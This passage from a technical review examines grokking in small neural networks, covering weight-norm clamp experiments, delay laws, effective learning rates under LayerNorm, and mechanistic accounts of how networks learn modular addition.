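A month later, Khanh and colleagues, from the same group, held the norm at several levels instead of one. They trained a small network without attention or normalisation layers on 40% of the sums modulo 59, with λ = 1. They first let it train freely and measured its critical norm at T_grok, which was about 54.6. In the other runs, they clamped the norm from a fixed step after memorisation, rescaling the weights after every update to hold it at a chosen multiple, ρ, of the critical norm. Clamped and free runs had the same starting weights, training sums and early training.

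The table gives the median T_grok over 16 runs, with 90% test accuracy as the threshold and a limit of 30,000 steps.

| ρ | Norm held | T_grok at η = 0.001 | T_grok at η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalised at every norm tested, including norms well above the critical one. A few runs at ρ = 1.30 had not finished by step 30,000, so the median of 27,925 is slightly too low.

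From ρ = 0.85 to 1.15, the times follow an exponential law:

T_grok ≈ A e^(7.5ρ)

Here A is a constant for each modulus. Raising the held norm by a tenth of the critical norm roughly doubles the time to generalise. This time is far more sensitive to the norm than in the free-decay law, where it depends on the norm only through its logarithm.

The clamp also weakens the effect of the learning rate. In free training, T_grok is roughly inversely proportional to η, so raising η eightfold should cut T_grok to about an eighth. Under the clamp, the same increase cut it by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2. Khanh and colleagues say that the norm dominates, changing T_grok by a factor of 19 compared with about 2 for the learning rate, though these factors depend on the ranges they tested. The more useful result is that the decay time, 1/(ηλ), no longer determines when grokking happens once the norm is fixed.

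### What the critical norm measures

If networks can generalise at any of these norms, it is odd that free runs generalise at nearly the same one. At λ = 3, Khanh and colleagues varied the learning rate tenfold, which changed T_grok sevenfold, but the critical norm stayed between 48.7 and 49.1. The critical norm also hardly depends on the accuracy threshold used to define T_grok. Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% at modulus 59 lowered the norm only from 55.0 to 54.2.

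They conclude that the critical norm is the level the norm happens to reach by the time the network generalises, not a level required for generalisation. The accuracy threshold has little effect, which fits this conclusion because it means the norm is changing slowly by then. If the norm has nearly levelled off, networks that generalise at quite different times will have almost the same norm when they do, so a stable critical norm is weak evidence that generalisation requires a threshold norm.

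*What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026) follows up the May and June papers, which have the same first author, and uses the same kind of network. Networks clamped at the critical norm (ρ = 1.00) from step 500 generalised sooner than free networks. At modulus 59, the clamped networks generalised at about step 3,700 and the free ones at about step 5,000. At modulus 97, the times were about 1,775 and 2,750. The free networks may be slower because they spend most of the wait above the critical norm.

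### Where the exponential law fails

The law fails at low norms if the task is small. At modulus 31, with the norm held at 0.85 times the critical value, Khanh and colleagues' networks memorised their training data, but their test accuracy rose slowly and they did not generalise within the limit. Khanh and colleagues suggest that the general solution needs some minimum norm, which is plausible, since small enough weights can't fit the training data either.

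At high norms, the measured times fell below the curve. A finer sweep of ten levels at modulus 59 followed the exponential up to ρ = 1.25, with an exponent of 7.64. At ρ = 1.30, T_grok was about 0.7 of the predicted value. The shortfall was larger at modulus 41, where T_grok was 39,000 steps and the prediction was about 100,000.

This flattening may come from rounding errors. Training programs usually store numbers to about seven significant digits. When the norm is large, the network's outputs are so far apart that the probability of the right answer can round to exactly 1, and that example then contributes almost nothing to the gradient. Truong repeated two of the clamps at modulus 59 with about sixteen digits. At ρ = 1.15, T_grok was about 12,200 steps, close to the 12,750 of the seven-digit runs. At ρ = 1.25, the seven-digit runs generalised at about step 25,400, but the sixteen-digit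 runs had not generalised by step 60,000.

With accurate arithmetic, the delay may therefore grow faster than the exponential law predicts. Truong excludes the affected runs and fits the law only up to ρ = 1.15. It isn't clear why rounding errors would make a network generalise sooner. Khanh and colleagues took the flattening as a sign that no norm makes the wait infinite, though they left open the possibility that one does. This result removes much of the support for their interpretation.

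The exponent also varies with the modulus. Khanh and colleagues found exponents of 7.9, 7.6, 7.4 and 7.1 at moduli 41, 53, 59 and 71. They treat the decline as noise and report a shared value of about 7.5. Truong later covered moduli from 43 to 113 and gave each slope per unit of norm. Multiplying those slopes by the critical norms gives exponents of about 8.7 at modulus 43, 7.6 at 59, 6.2 at 97 and 6.1 at 113. The decline therefore looks real, though 7.5 is a reasonable average for moduli between about 40 and 70.

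Other architectures have different exponents. Khanh and colleagues also clamped the weight norm of a one-layer attention model without normalisation layers. Its median T_grok was 718 steps at ρ = 0.85, 6,608 at 1.00 and 73,966 at 1.15, which gives an exponent of about 15. In this model, raising the held norm by a tenth of the critical norm multiplies T_grok by nearly five.

### When a delay looks like prevention

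With such steep growth, the step limit can change an experiment's apparent result. Khanh and colleagues had earlier used a limit of 20,000 steps and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. When they raised the limit to 160,000, all 12 networks held at ρ = 1.30, with η = 0.001 and modulus 59, generalised between steps 20,000 and 47,000. Holding the attention model at ρ = 1.15 also seemed to prevent grokking until they ran it past 30,000 steps.

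The May freezes had the same limit of 30,000 steps but a much higher norm. Truong and colleagues froze the norm at about 109, which is about 2.3 times the norm of 48 (V of about 2,310) at which their successful runs generalised. In the June experiments, an excess of only 15% made the wait between 3 and 11 times as long. We can't extrapolate the exponential law to an excess of 130%, and the May transformer had normalisation layers, which weaken the effect of the total norm. Still, a long delay would also produce three failures within 30,000 steps, so these failures are little evidence that a frozen norm makes grokking impossible.

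In May, the group called a fall in the norm causally necessary, but in June they showed networks generalising at a constant norm and described this as confirming their earlier account. The June result does confirm that the norm affects the timing, but it contradicts the claim of necessity, at least for networks without normalisation layers.

Truong later ran an experiment much closer to a repeat of the freeze. After 800 steps of free training, when the networks had memorised their data but not generalised, Truong copied each network and continued training the copies in four ways. The table gives the median number of further steps before the network generalised.

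| Treatment after step 800 | Modulus 59 | Modulus 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm lowered by 13% and held | 1,525 | 1,338 |
| No clamp | 4,225 | 1,950 |
| Norm held at its current value | 7,200 | 6,600 |
| Norm raised by 15% and held | 24,162 | 21,600 |

All 12 networks generalised under every treatment, so grokking in this network does not require a falling norm. Stopping the norm from falling did make the wait longer, by a factor of 1.7 at modulus 59 and 3.4 at modulus 97. Judging by the exponential law, the norm at step 800 was only about 10 to 25% above the critical norm, which would explain why these networks generalised and the ones frozen in May did not.

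The experiment also answers the objection that rescaling the weights thousands of times might itself disturb training and cause the delay. Truong rescaled the weights after every step in three of the four treatments, and their delays differed by a factor of about 16, so the delay must depend mainly on the value at which the clamp holds the norm.

### What the clamp does to weight decay

The clamped networks had weight decay switched on, with λ = 1, but the clamp cancels it almost completely. An AdamW step with decay can be written as

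(1 − ηλ)θ − ηu = (1 − ηλ)[θ − η′u], with η′ = η/(1 − ηλ)

The clamp then multiplies the whole vector by whatever number brings its length back to the chosen norm, R. The factor 1 − ηλ changes only the length, so it drops out:

θ ← R(θ − η′u) / ‖θ − η′u‖

This is exactly the step that a clamped network without weight decay would take at the learning rate η′. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, η′ is 0.001001, or 0.1% higher than η. The result holds only if the decay is decoupled and removes the same fraction from every clamped weight. This is true of the June experiments except for the biases, which Khanh and colleagues exempted from both the decay and the clamp.

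Clamped networks therefore generalise with no net movement toward the origin. This is strong evidence against the simplest causal claim, that a network generalises because its whole weight vector shrinks. λ also has almost no effect on a clamped network, which explains why the decay time no longer determines how soon it generalises.

Individual weights can still shrink when a clamp holds the weight norm fixed. Suppose a network has two weights, 3 and 4, so its norm is 5. A gradient step adds 0.1 to the second weight and leaves the first alone. To restore the norm, the clamp multiplies both by 0.984, which gives 2.95 and 4.04. If this happens at every step, the first weight shrinks toward zero while the norm stays at 5.

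A clamp is a form of weight decay that shrinks the weights just enough at each step to cancel the growth caused by the gradient. The gradient usually does cause some growth, because cross-entropy keeps pushing the weights outward. The clamp experiments therefore don't rule out the idea that networks generalise because decay removes the weights that the gradient doesn't renew.

This idea might explain why the delay depends on the held norm. In Truong's free runs, the norm was still falling after step 800, so decay was removing more than the gradient added. Holding the norm constant removes less, and those networks took longer to grok. At a higher norm, the gradient probably lengthens the vector by a smaller fraction per step, so the clamp would remove old weights even more slowly. Neither June paper reports how much the clamp shrinks the weights at each step. Anyone repeating the experiment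 could record that number and check whether networks grok later when it is smaller.

### Changing the norm once

If a network generalises when its norm crosses a threshold, lowering the norm once should make it generalise sooner. In the May experiments, Truong and colleagues also multiplied all the weights by 0.9 at T_mem in three runs, then continued training normally. This lowered V by 19%. With their fitted constants, their delay law predicts that these networks will generalise about 420 steps sooner. The median change was a delay of 80 steps, with a confidence interval from 353 steps sooner to 419 steps later. The result does not support the law, but three runs are too few to be sure.

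In a more severe test in the June version, Khanh and colleagues rescaled the norm once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times the critical norm, then let it change freely. T_grok stayed within about 15% of its value in undisturbed runs. Rescaling only the embedding, the hidden layer or the output layer to 0.8 times its original size changed T_grok by at most about 3%.

At 0.70 times the critical norm, V is about half the value at which free networks generalise, so the delay law predicts no further delay. The network nevertheless generalised at nearly the usual time, which rules out crossing the critical norm as a trigger. Uniform rescaling also leaves the direction of the weight vector unchanged, so training still has to rotate the vector as far as before.

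Khanh and colleagues attribute the small effect to the optimiser, which soon brings the norm back to its usual path. When they started training with smaller weights and no clamp, the norm also moved back toward the critical norm, and the networks generalised at about the usual time. So in *Omnigrok*, the smaller starting weights were probably not enough to remove the delay on their own, and keeping the norm constant mattered more.

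Starting with small weights does help on some other tasks. In Liu and colleagues' toy imitation problem, networks that started at half the usual size generalised quickly with or without weight decay. Small starting weights also remove the guaranteed delay in Xu and colleagues' ridge regression. Modular addition may be different because memorising the sums makes the norm grow. In Khanh and colleagues' free runs, the norm peaked at around step 340, no matter how small a share of it came from the starting weights.

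### Comparison with stronger and weaker decay

Holding the norm low might just be another way of applying stronger weight decay. To check, Khanh and colleagues trained networks without clamping the norm, at λ = 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and plotted T_grok against the norm at the time of grokking. Stronger decay gave lower norms and earlier generalisation. The networks clamped below the critical norm fell on the same curve, so Khanh and colleagues don't claim that clamping the norm low has a separate effect.

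According to the paper, the long delays at high clamps must be due to the norm itself, because no weight decay setting reaches norms of 63 to 71. But the comparison includes no value of λ below 1, and elsewhere the paper reports a critical norm of about 63 at λ = 0.3, which is the norm held at ρ = 1.15.

The timing may match too. A free network at λ = 1 takes about 5,000 steps, so if the delay is proportional to 1/λ, one at λ = 0.3 should take about 16,000. The clamped networks took 13,426. This estimate is rough because the paper gives no T_grok for λ = 0.3, but it suggests that high clamps may resemble weaker decay, just as low clamps resemble stronger decay. On sparse parity, Khanh and colleagues reproduced the effect of a high clamp by reducing λ. We would also expect this resemblance if a clamp removes old weights at a rate that depends on the held norm.

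### Different timing at the same norm

If the norm alone determined when a network generalises, networks with the same norm throughout training would generalise at the same time. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (April 2026) reports a test of this on a transformer. At every training step, the researchers blended 10% of another example's internal representation into each example's own, just before the output layer. This was meant to stop the representations from concentrating in a few directions, which they usually do before the network generalises.

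Undisturbed networks generalised at step 14,360 on average, and networks with blending at step 19,420. In a further 30 runs with blending, the group also rescaled the weights to follow the norm curve of the undisturbed networks. Of these, 28 generalised within 50,000 steps, at step 22,664 on average. They took 58% longer on average than the undisturbed networks despite having the same norm curve, so the norm curve can't alone determine the timing.

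The group concludes that the concentration of representations, not the norm, is the main driver. The control doesn't show this, because blending also changes the gradients and AdamW's record of them, as the group acknowledges. The control also doesn't show that the norm is irrelevant. Networks with blending took about 3,200 steps longer to grok when the group also matched their norm, whereas we would expect no difference if the norm had no effect. The difference could still be chance, because grokking times varied widely and only ten runs had blending alone.

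Truong ran a cleaner test in June by dividing the network's outputs by a fixed number, τ, before computing the loss. A τ above 1 makes the network less confident without changing its weights. At modulus 59, networks with their weight norm held at ρ = 1.15 generalised at step 12,600 with τ = 1 and at step 3,450 with τ = 1.7. The memorisation time, T_mem, hardly changed, so the higher τ did not speed up all of training. The norm was the same in both cases, so the total norm can't be the direct cause of most of the delay.

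This is probably because larger weights produce larger outputs. The network multiplies its input by three weight matrices in turn, so weights that are 15% larger should make the outputs about 1.15³ = 1.52 times as large. Dividing them by 1.5 should nearly undo the effect of the higher norm. With τ = 1.5, the outputs were within 3% of their size at the critical norm, and T_grok fell to 4,700 steps, compared with 3,675 at the critical norm. Truong estimates that matching the output size exactly removes 83% of the extra delay at modulus 59 and 89% at modulus 97. The remaining delay could be because each step is smaller relative to larger weights.

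Truong also kept the total norm at its critical value and moved some of it between the embedding and the output layer. T_grok then ranged from 1,825 to 4,012 steps at modulus 59, although three of the 12 networks failed to generalise at one extreme. Output size hardly changed, so it can't explain this. Truong suggests that a smaller or larger embedding changes what the network can represent.

The effect of the norm also depends on the loss function. Squared loss trains the outputs to match fixed targets, so a higher norm can't make them much larger. Holding the norm 15% above its critical value still increased T_grok, but only by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, compared with 3.4 under cross-entropy. So the norm can delay generalisation without making the outputs much larger, and Truong does not identify how.

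## Networks whose output does not depend on the size of the weights

In the June clamp experiments, holding the weight norm higher delayed generalisation mostly because larger weights produced larger outputs. This explanation can't apply where weights can grow or shrink without changing the outputs. Every ReLU network allows some changes like this, and normalisation layers, which most modern transformers contain, allow many more.

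### Moving scale from one layer to the next

Take a ReLU network with two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, and no biases. Multiply every weight in the first layer by a positive number c and divide every weight in the second by c. The hidden values become c times as large, and the second layer undoes the change:

(W₂/c) ReLU(cW₁x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x)

The network gives the same output for every input, but its squared norm is now

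V = c²‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²/c²

If both matrices start with norm 3, V is 18 at c = 1, about 38 at c = 2 and about 900 at c = 10. Matrices in an attention head can be rescaled in a similar way. According to *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), only the product of the head's output and value matrices matters, so doubling one and halving the other doesn't change what the head computes.

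Soon after *Omnigrok* appeared, Hobbhahn (2022) summarised it on the AI Alignment Forum in *Paper+Summary*. A commenter called Razied objected that the weight norm is a strange thing to measure, because anyone can raise the norm of a generalising network without changing what it computes.

Michaud, who co-wrote *Omnigrok*, agreed that the relationship between norm and generalisation is imperfect. But training doesn't sample at random from the networks with a given norm. In *Omnigrok*'s fixed-norm runs, training found solutions that generalised at some norms but not others. Michaud suggested that the norm may affect how common each kind of solution is, rather than whether it exists. The gap between training and test performance often appeared only with a reduced training set, and Michaud did not know why.

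The reply seems right about clamp experiments, but the objection is still a reason not to treat a critical norm as a property of the function a network has learned. Weight decay limits the problem over time. When the steps are small, plain gradient descent changes ‖W₁‖² and ‖W₂‖² by the same amount, because slightly enlarging either layer has the same effect on the outputs. Only weight decay shrinks the difference between them, at the rate 2ηλ, so the layers are nearly balanced after a few decay times.

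While the layers are rebalancing, V can fall without any change in the function, from 38 to 18 in the example above. With a fixed threshold, the delay law would predict a delay 0.38 decay times longer for the unbalanced network than for the balanced one, although both compute the same function.

The two versions train differently, however. At c = 2, the first layer's weights double and its gradient halves, so each step of plain gradient descent changes that layer, relative to its weights, a quarter as much as at c = 1. The second layer changes four times as much as at c = 1. The size of the weights can therefore affect training even when it doesn't affect the current outputs.

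### How LayerNorm cancels scale

LayerNorm is a common normalisation layer. It takes the list of numbers z that one part of a network passes to the next, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation:

LN(z) = γ(z − mean)/√(variance + ε) + b

Here γ and b are learned numbers for each entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Before γ and b are applied, the lists (1, 2, 6) and (10, 20, 60) both become (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). If a single matrix produces z, multiplying that matrix by any positive number therefore has practically no effect on the rest of the network. Weights with this property are called scale-invariant. RMSNorm, a simpler variant that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, also cancels scale.

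A transformer with LayerNorm is only partly scale-invariant. Its normalisation layers usually act on a sum of contributions from the embedding, the attention and the later layers. A normalisation layer's output stays the same if the whole sum doubles, but changes if only one contribution does. The query and key matrices, which compute the attention scores, usually come after a normalisation layer, so their size still sets how sharply the network concentrates its attention, unless the network normalises the queries and keys too.

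Weight decay by itself does even less in these networks than in an ordinary ReLU network, because shrinking scale-invariant weights doesn't even change the loss. Li (2026), in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*, concludes that ordinary decay can no longer simplify such weights once the network has memorised its data and the gradient has vanished.

Li tried a different kind of decay, which subtracts the same amount from each of a matrix's singular values. These measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input along different directions, so the subtraction changes their relative sizes as well as the overall size of the matrix. Li trained a two-layer transformer with normalised queries and keys on 40% of the sums modulo 97. The model passed 95% test accuracy within 3,000 steps with the new decay, but stayed below 50% with ordinary decay.

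This is weak evidence that ordinary decay had stopped working. The largest λ Li tried was 0.05. At the common learning rate of 0.001, that gives a decay time of 20,000 steps, so a run of 3,000 steps would cover less than a sixth of it. Li also acknowledges that the results need repeating with more random seeds. Under cross-entropy, the gradient gets small but doesn't vanish, so decay can still act indirectly.

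### The effective learning rate

For scale-invariant weights, the loss satisfies L(cθ) = L(θ) for every positive c. Moving along θ therefore doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to θ. The gradient also shrinks as the weights grow. At cθ it is 1/c times as large as at θ, because the same change in direction requires a movement c times as long.

Write r for the norm of θ and θ̂ for the vector of length 1 in the same direction. A step of plain gradient descent is then

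θ − η∇L(θ) = r[θ̂ − (η/r²)∇L(θ̂)]

The factor r in front has no effect on the outputs, so the direction of the weights changes exactly as it would for weights of length 1 with a learning rate of η/r², which is called the effective learning rate. One factor of 1/r appears because the gradient shrinks as the weights grow, and the other because a step of a given size turns a longer vector less.

Adam removes the scale of the gradient, so its step u is about the same whatever the value of r:

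θ − ηu = r[θ̂ − (η/r)u]

The effective learning rate is then about η/r. Halving the norm doubles it under Adam and quadruples it under plain gradient descent.

Without decay, the norm of scale-invariant weights tends to grow, because steps perpendicular to a vector make it longer. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that the effective learning rate then falls, even if η stays constant. Decay raises the effective learning rate, because shrinking the weights makes each later update larger relative to them. One decay time of shrinkage from decay alone multiplies the effective learning rate by 2.7 under Adam and by 7.4 under plain gradient descent.

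The effective learning rate stops rising when the norm reaches its floor, but the weight vector keeps changing direction as new updates replace old ones. If the new updates are unrelated to the old vector, the cosine of the angle between the current weights and those from t steps ago is about e^(−ηλt). After one decay time, the vector has turned by about 68 degrees, and its length is unchanged.

This is another possible source of the scaling claim. Pracher and colleagues derive the 1/(ηλ) scaling for networks whose outputs change by a fixed power when all the weights change by the same factor, a condition that normalisation generally breaks. But if a network generalises once the direction of its weights has changed enough, the delay can be proportional to the decay time even at a constant norm. This is only a rough argument, because real updates are not random.

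Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, found a long plateau at nearly constant norm in a network without normalisation layers. The network had to tell whether two numbers had the same parity. Across 30 runs, the norm stayed within about 4% of its value at memorisation until test accuracy began to rise. In one run, the network fitted its training data at step 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at about step 9,600. The time between these two steps was about 46 decay times, with η = 0.001 and λ = 5.

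Lin and Wang also raised or lowered λ for 500 steps at different points on the plateau. Early in that run, the effects followed no stable pattern. After about step 5,000, raising λ consistently brought generalisation forward and lowering λ delayed it. Decay can therefore affect the timing even when the norm in the undisturbed run is flat. The brief changes in λ would also have changed the norm a little, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of the norm. Lin and Wang also selected runs with long plateaus, and only 105 of 1,000 met their criteria.

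### Raising the effective learning rate

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* that the effective learning rate, not the norm on its own, is responsible for grokking. They trained transformers with one attention block on 20% of the sums modulo 117, using Adam, for a million steps. Almost all the networks fitted the training data nearly perfectly, typically within 1,000 steps. Because the split treated 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as separate examples, a network that had learned only to ignore the order of the numbers would get about 20% of the test sums right.

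They swept over learning rates and weight decay coefficients twice without LayerNorm, first letting the weight norm change freely and then periodically rescaling the weights to their original norm. They then added LayerNorm.

| LayerNorm | Weight norm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Free | Fast, consistent generalisation only with strong decay |
| No | Periodically restored | Fast, consistent generalisation |
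| Yes | Periodically restored | No generalisation |
| Yes | Periodically restored, with decay on LayerNorm's γ | Generalisation |

In the free networks, a larger λ could compensate for a smaller η, and vice versa, as the scaling claim predicts. But η had a stronger effect than λ, which is mild evidence against the delay law, since the law treats the two alike. The March runs of Khanh and colleagues were also more sensitive to η than the law predicts, although the May runs were not.

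The second row of the table again shows that networks can generalise without the norm falling below its starting value. It is less clear that the effective learning rate explains the speed. Without LayerNorm, preventing the norm from growing also prevents the outputs from growing, and Truong's experiments suggest that output size accounts for most of the delay at a high norm. These networks are also not scale-invariant, so η/r only roughly indicates how fast they change.

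Lyle and colleagues explain why a larger update relative to the weights might matter by looking at which ReLU neurons respond to which inputs. If a neuron's weights receive a random update x times their size, the chance that the update switches off the neuron for an input it was responding to is arctan(x)/π, or about 3% for x = 0.1 and 0.3% for x = 0.01. Large updates can therefore replace the features a network uses to memorise its data. Small updates can still add up, so by this argument a low effective learning rate should slow this replacement, not stop it.

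Their most direct test used LayerNorm, a fixed weight norm and weight decay on γ. They first trained at a learning rate too low to cause grokking, then raised it and gradually lowered it again. Raising it to 0.01 made the network generalise, even after several hundred thousand steps at the low rate, but raising it to 0.001 did not. The rise to 0.01 also changed which neurons responded to which inputs.

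This is good evidence that a higher learning rate can start generalisation without a fall in the norm of the weight matrices, but it does not fully separate the effect of the learning rate from that of decay. If the optimiser multiplies decay by the learning rate η, as AdamW does, raising η also makes γ shrink faster, and these networks needed γ to shrink. Raising η while lowering the decay on γ by the same factor would separate the two effects.

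### Why LayerNorm can stop a network from generalising

The failure in the third row of the table is a problem for any account based only on the effective learning rate. Lyle and colleagues attribute it to attention. LayerNorm makes the inputs to attention much larger at the start of training than they would be without it, so each position concentrates its attention on very few symbols. A network with a free norm can spread its attention again by shrinking its query and key matrices, but if the norm is fixed, γ has to shrink instead.

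Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, provide independent evidence that attention matters. They placed LayerNorm at different points in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. With LayerNorm only on the inputs to the queries and keys, attention became more concentrated and the network did not generalise within 10,000 passes through the training data. The network needs information from both positions to add two numbers, and this is harder to get if it attends almost entirely to one.

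LayerNorm had the opposite effect elsewhere. Networks generalised much sooner with LayerNorm only on the inputs to the values, which carry the information that attention passes on, and soonest with it only on the inputs to the MLP, the pair of layers after attention. Singh and colleagues suggest that a memorising network relies on the size of the MLP's inputs as a shortcut. When they removed that size information from a network without LayerNorm, its training loss rose sharply during memorisation, but much less once the network had generalised.

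So adding LayerNorm makes some weights scale-invariant, but it also changes which solutions are easy to learn, and that effect depends on where the LayerNorm is placed. Comparing networks with and without LayerNorm is therefore not enough to tell how much of any difference in grokking time comes from the effective learning rate.

Output size also has a more complicated effect than the clamp experiments suggest. Singh and colleagues found that multiplying the outputs by a larger constant made generalisation earlier in networks without LayerNorm whose norm could change freely. Truong held the norm above its critical value and found that dividing the outputs made generalisation earlier. One possible reason, which neither experiment tests, is that a larger multiplier lets a network fit its data with smaller weights unless a clamp stops the weights from shrinking.

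### Norms and clamps in networks with LayerNorm

In June 2026, Khanh and colleagues measured the critical norm in a one-layer attention model with LayerNorm. When they varied the share of sums used for training, the total norm at T_grok had a relative spread of 15 to 17%, compared with 1 to 2% in their network without attention or normalisation. The norm of the output layer had a spread of only 3 to 5%, and it varied by about 4% over a tenfold range of learning rates at fixed λ.

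The output layer comes after the final LayerNorm, so the size of its weights directly affects the size of the outputs. Khanh and colleagues conclude that the output layer's weight norm is the one to measure in such a network, because LayerNorm lets the earlier weights change in size without changing the function the network computes. This is broadly right, but too strong for individual matrices, since changing the size of one matrix's contribution still changes the mixture that LayerNorm receives.

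A norm can be steady without controlling when grokking happens. When Khanh and colleagues held the output layer's norm above its usual value, grokking took at most about twice as long. Clamping a group of earlier weights had a comparable effect. If the output layer's norm set the timing, clamping it should have delayed grokking much more than clamping other weights did. For the earlier weights, a modest delay would be expected if a higher norm mainly lowered the effective learning rate.

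They did not rule out a combination of several norms. But in the same type of model without LayerNorm, grokking took about 11 times as long when the total norm was held 15% above its critical value as when it was held at that value. This contrast suggests that the norm has a strong effect only when the weights can change the size of the outputs.

### The norm against the learning rate

Khanh and colleagues use their clamp experiments without LayerNorm to dispute the claim that grokking depends on the effective learning rate. They point out that the held norm had a 19-fold effect, while the learning rate had about a twofold effect. The norm and the learning rate were varied over ranges of very different sizes, and accounting for this strengthens their case.

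The held norm rose by only 53%. If only η/r mattered, this would have the same effect as cutting the learning rate η by about a third. Raising η eightfold never changed the grokking time by more than a factor of about 3.2. If the time follows a power of η, cutting η by a third would make grokking take about 1.3 times as long, not 19 times. The effective learning rate can therefore explain very little of the delay in that network.

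This result covers networks without normalisation, where the weight norm affects the outputs. It makes it doubtful that the effective learning rate explains why Lyle and colleagues saw faster generalisation when they restored the norm in networks without LayerNorm. It does not contradict their experiment with LayerNorm, in which a higher learning rate started generalisation at a fixed weight norm.

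A sharper test would use a network whose clamped weights are all scale-invariant, and would vary both the norm they are held at and their learning rate. Under Adam, doubling both should leave the grokking time unchanged, as long as the other weights keep the same learning rate. If the grokking time still changed, something other than the effective learning rate would have to explain the change.

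## What the network learns while test accuracy is flat

The weight norm, the output size and the effective learning rate all affect how fast a network changes during the delay, but they don't describe what it is learning. For modular addition, researchers have largely worked this out by studying the internals of trained networks.

### Adding numbers by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) extended the analysis in Nanda and Lieberum's post. They used the same training settings and the same task, addition modulo 113, and found that the trained network solved each sum in three steps.

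- It placed each number a on a circle at the angle wa and stored the cosine and sine of that angle. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency.
- It combined two numbers into their sum with the rule cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar rule for the sine. The modulus takes care of itself, because the angle 113w is a whole number of turns.
- For each possible answer c, it computed cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.

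On a single wave, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998, so one wave barely separates them. The network added up waves at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

A weighted sum of these five waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network uses these waves to compute its answers.

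### Memorisation, formation and cleanup

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure how much the network relied on them at earlier stages of training. One of their measures, the restricted loss, uses only the five-frequency part of the outputs. Another, the excluded loss, measures the error on the training examples with that part removed. A network that has only memorised its data performs almost as well without these frequencies, so a rising excluded loss means that the network has come to depend on them.

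In the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised the training sums without using the waves. From step 1,400 to step 9,400, the training and test losses stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall as the general solution formed. From step 9,400 to step 14,000, the memorising weights disappeared and the test loss dropped. Nanda and colleagues call this last phase cleanup.

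The squared norm, V, fell smoothly while the general solution was forming and fell fastest during cleanup. The delay law of Khanh and colleagues doesn't describe this curve, because it assumes an exponential decline toward a fixed floor, which is steepest at the start. Here the decline steepened eight decay times after memorisation. Their networks trained on more of the sums and grokked after about one decay time, so formation and cleanup may have overlapped too much for the steepening to be visible.

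Weight decay seems to matter while the general solution forms as well as during cleanup. In a typical run without it, the network didn't grok and the excluded loss didn't rise, so the general solution apparently wasn't forming.

These measures can't forecast grokking, because the five frequencies are known only from the finished network. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers usually derive progress measures from the end of training and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when grokking will happen.

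### Why weight decay favours the general solution

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the switch as a competition between two circuits, or parts of the network that each compute an answer, one by memorising and the other by generalising. Cross-entropy rewards larger outputs, while weight decay penalises larger weights. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same outputs with a smaller weight norm. If the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network should memorise first and switch later.

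They illustrated this with a simulation of two fixed lookup tables. Both gave the right answers on the training data, but the memorising table gave confident wrong answers on the test data. Training adjusted only the strength of each table, w_G for the general one and w_M for the memorising one. At full strength, the general table had norm 1 and the memorising table had norm 2. The combined squared norm was

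V = w_G^(2/κ) + 4w_M^(2/κ)

where κ sets how quickly a circuit's outputs grow with its weights. The simulation used κ = 1.2.

Suppose the two tables' strengths add up to 1, so that the training outputs stay the same. With only the memorising table, V is 4. V is lowest, at about 0.92, when the general table is eight times as strong as the memorising one. So V can fall by more than three quarters because the network has changed how it produces the same training outputs.

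The simulation grokked with these settings. When Varma and colleagues raised the general table's norm to 4, the test loss never fell. When they let the network learn both tables equally fast, there was no delay.

In the comments on Nanda and Lieberum's post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the switch from memorising to generalising begins. His concern was that strengthening a weak general solution adds to the weight norm, while weakening the memorised answers to make room for it should raise the loss. Nanda replied that both changes seem to happen together, but was not confident about the explanation.

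The formula for V gives a partial answer. Moving 1% of the strength from the memorising table to the general one lowers V from 4 to about 3.93 when κ = 1.2, so decay favours the switch from the start. When κ = 3, the same move raises V to about 4.02, so decay works against the general circuit until that circuit is stronger. κ would be the number of layers in a bias-free ReLU network, which suggests that in deeper networks something other than decay has to start the general circuit. But the formula is only a rough guide, because circuits in a real network share weights.

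### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

A memorising circuit has to store every training example, so it should need a larger norm as the dataset grows, whereas a general circuit should not. Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on so much data that the waves produced nearly all of the output. To produce outputs of a given size, the memorising networks needed larger norms as the dataset grew, but the general ones did not.

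The two circuits should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Below that size, weight decay should favour memorisation. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that a network that already generalises should stop doing so if it continues training on a small enough subset of its data, which they called ungrokking.

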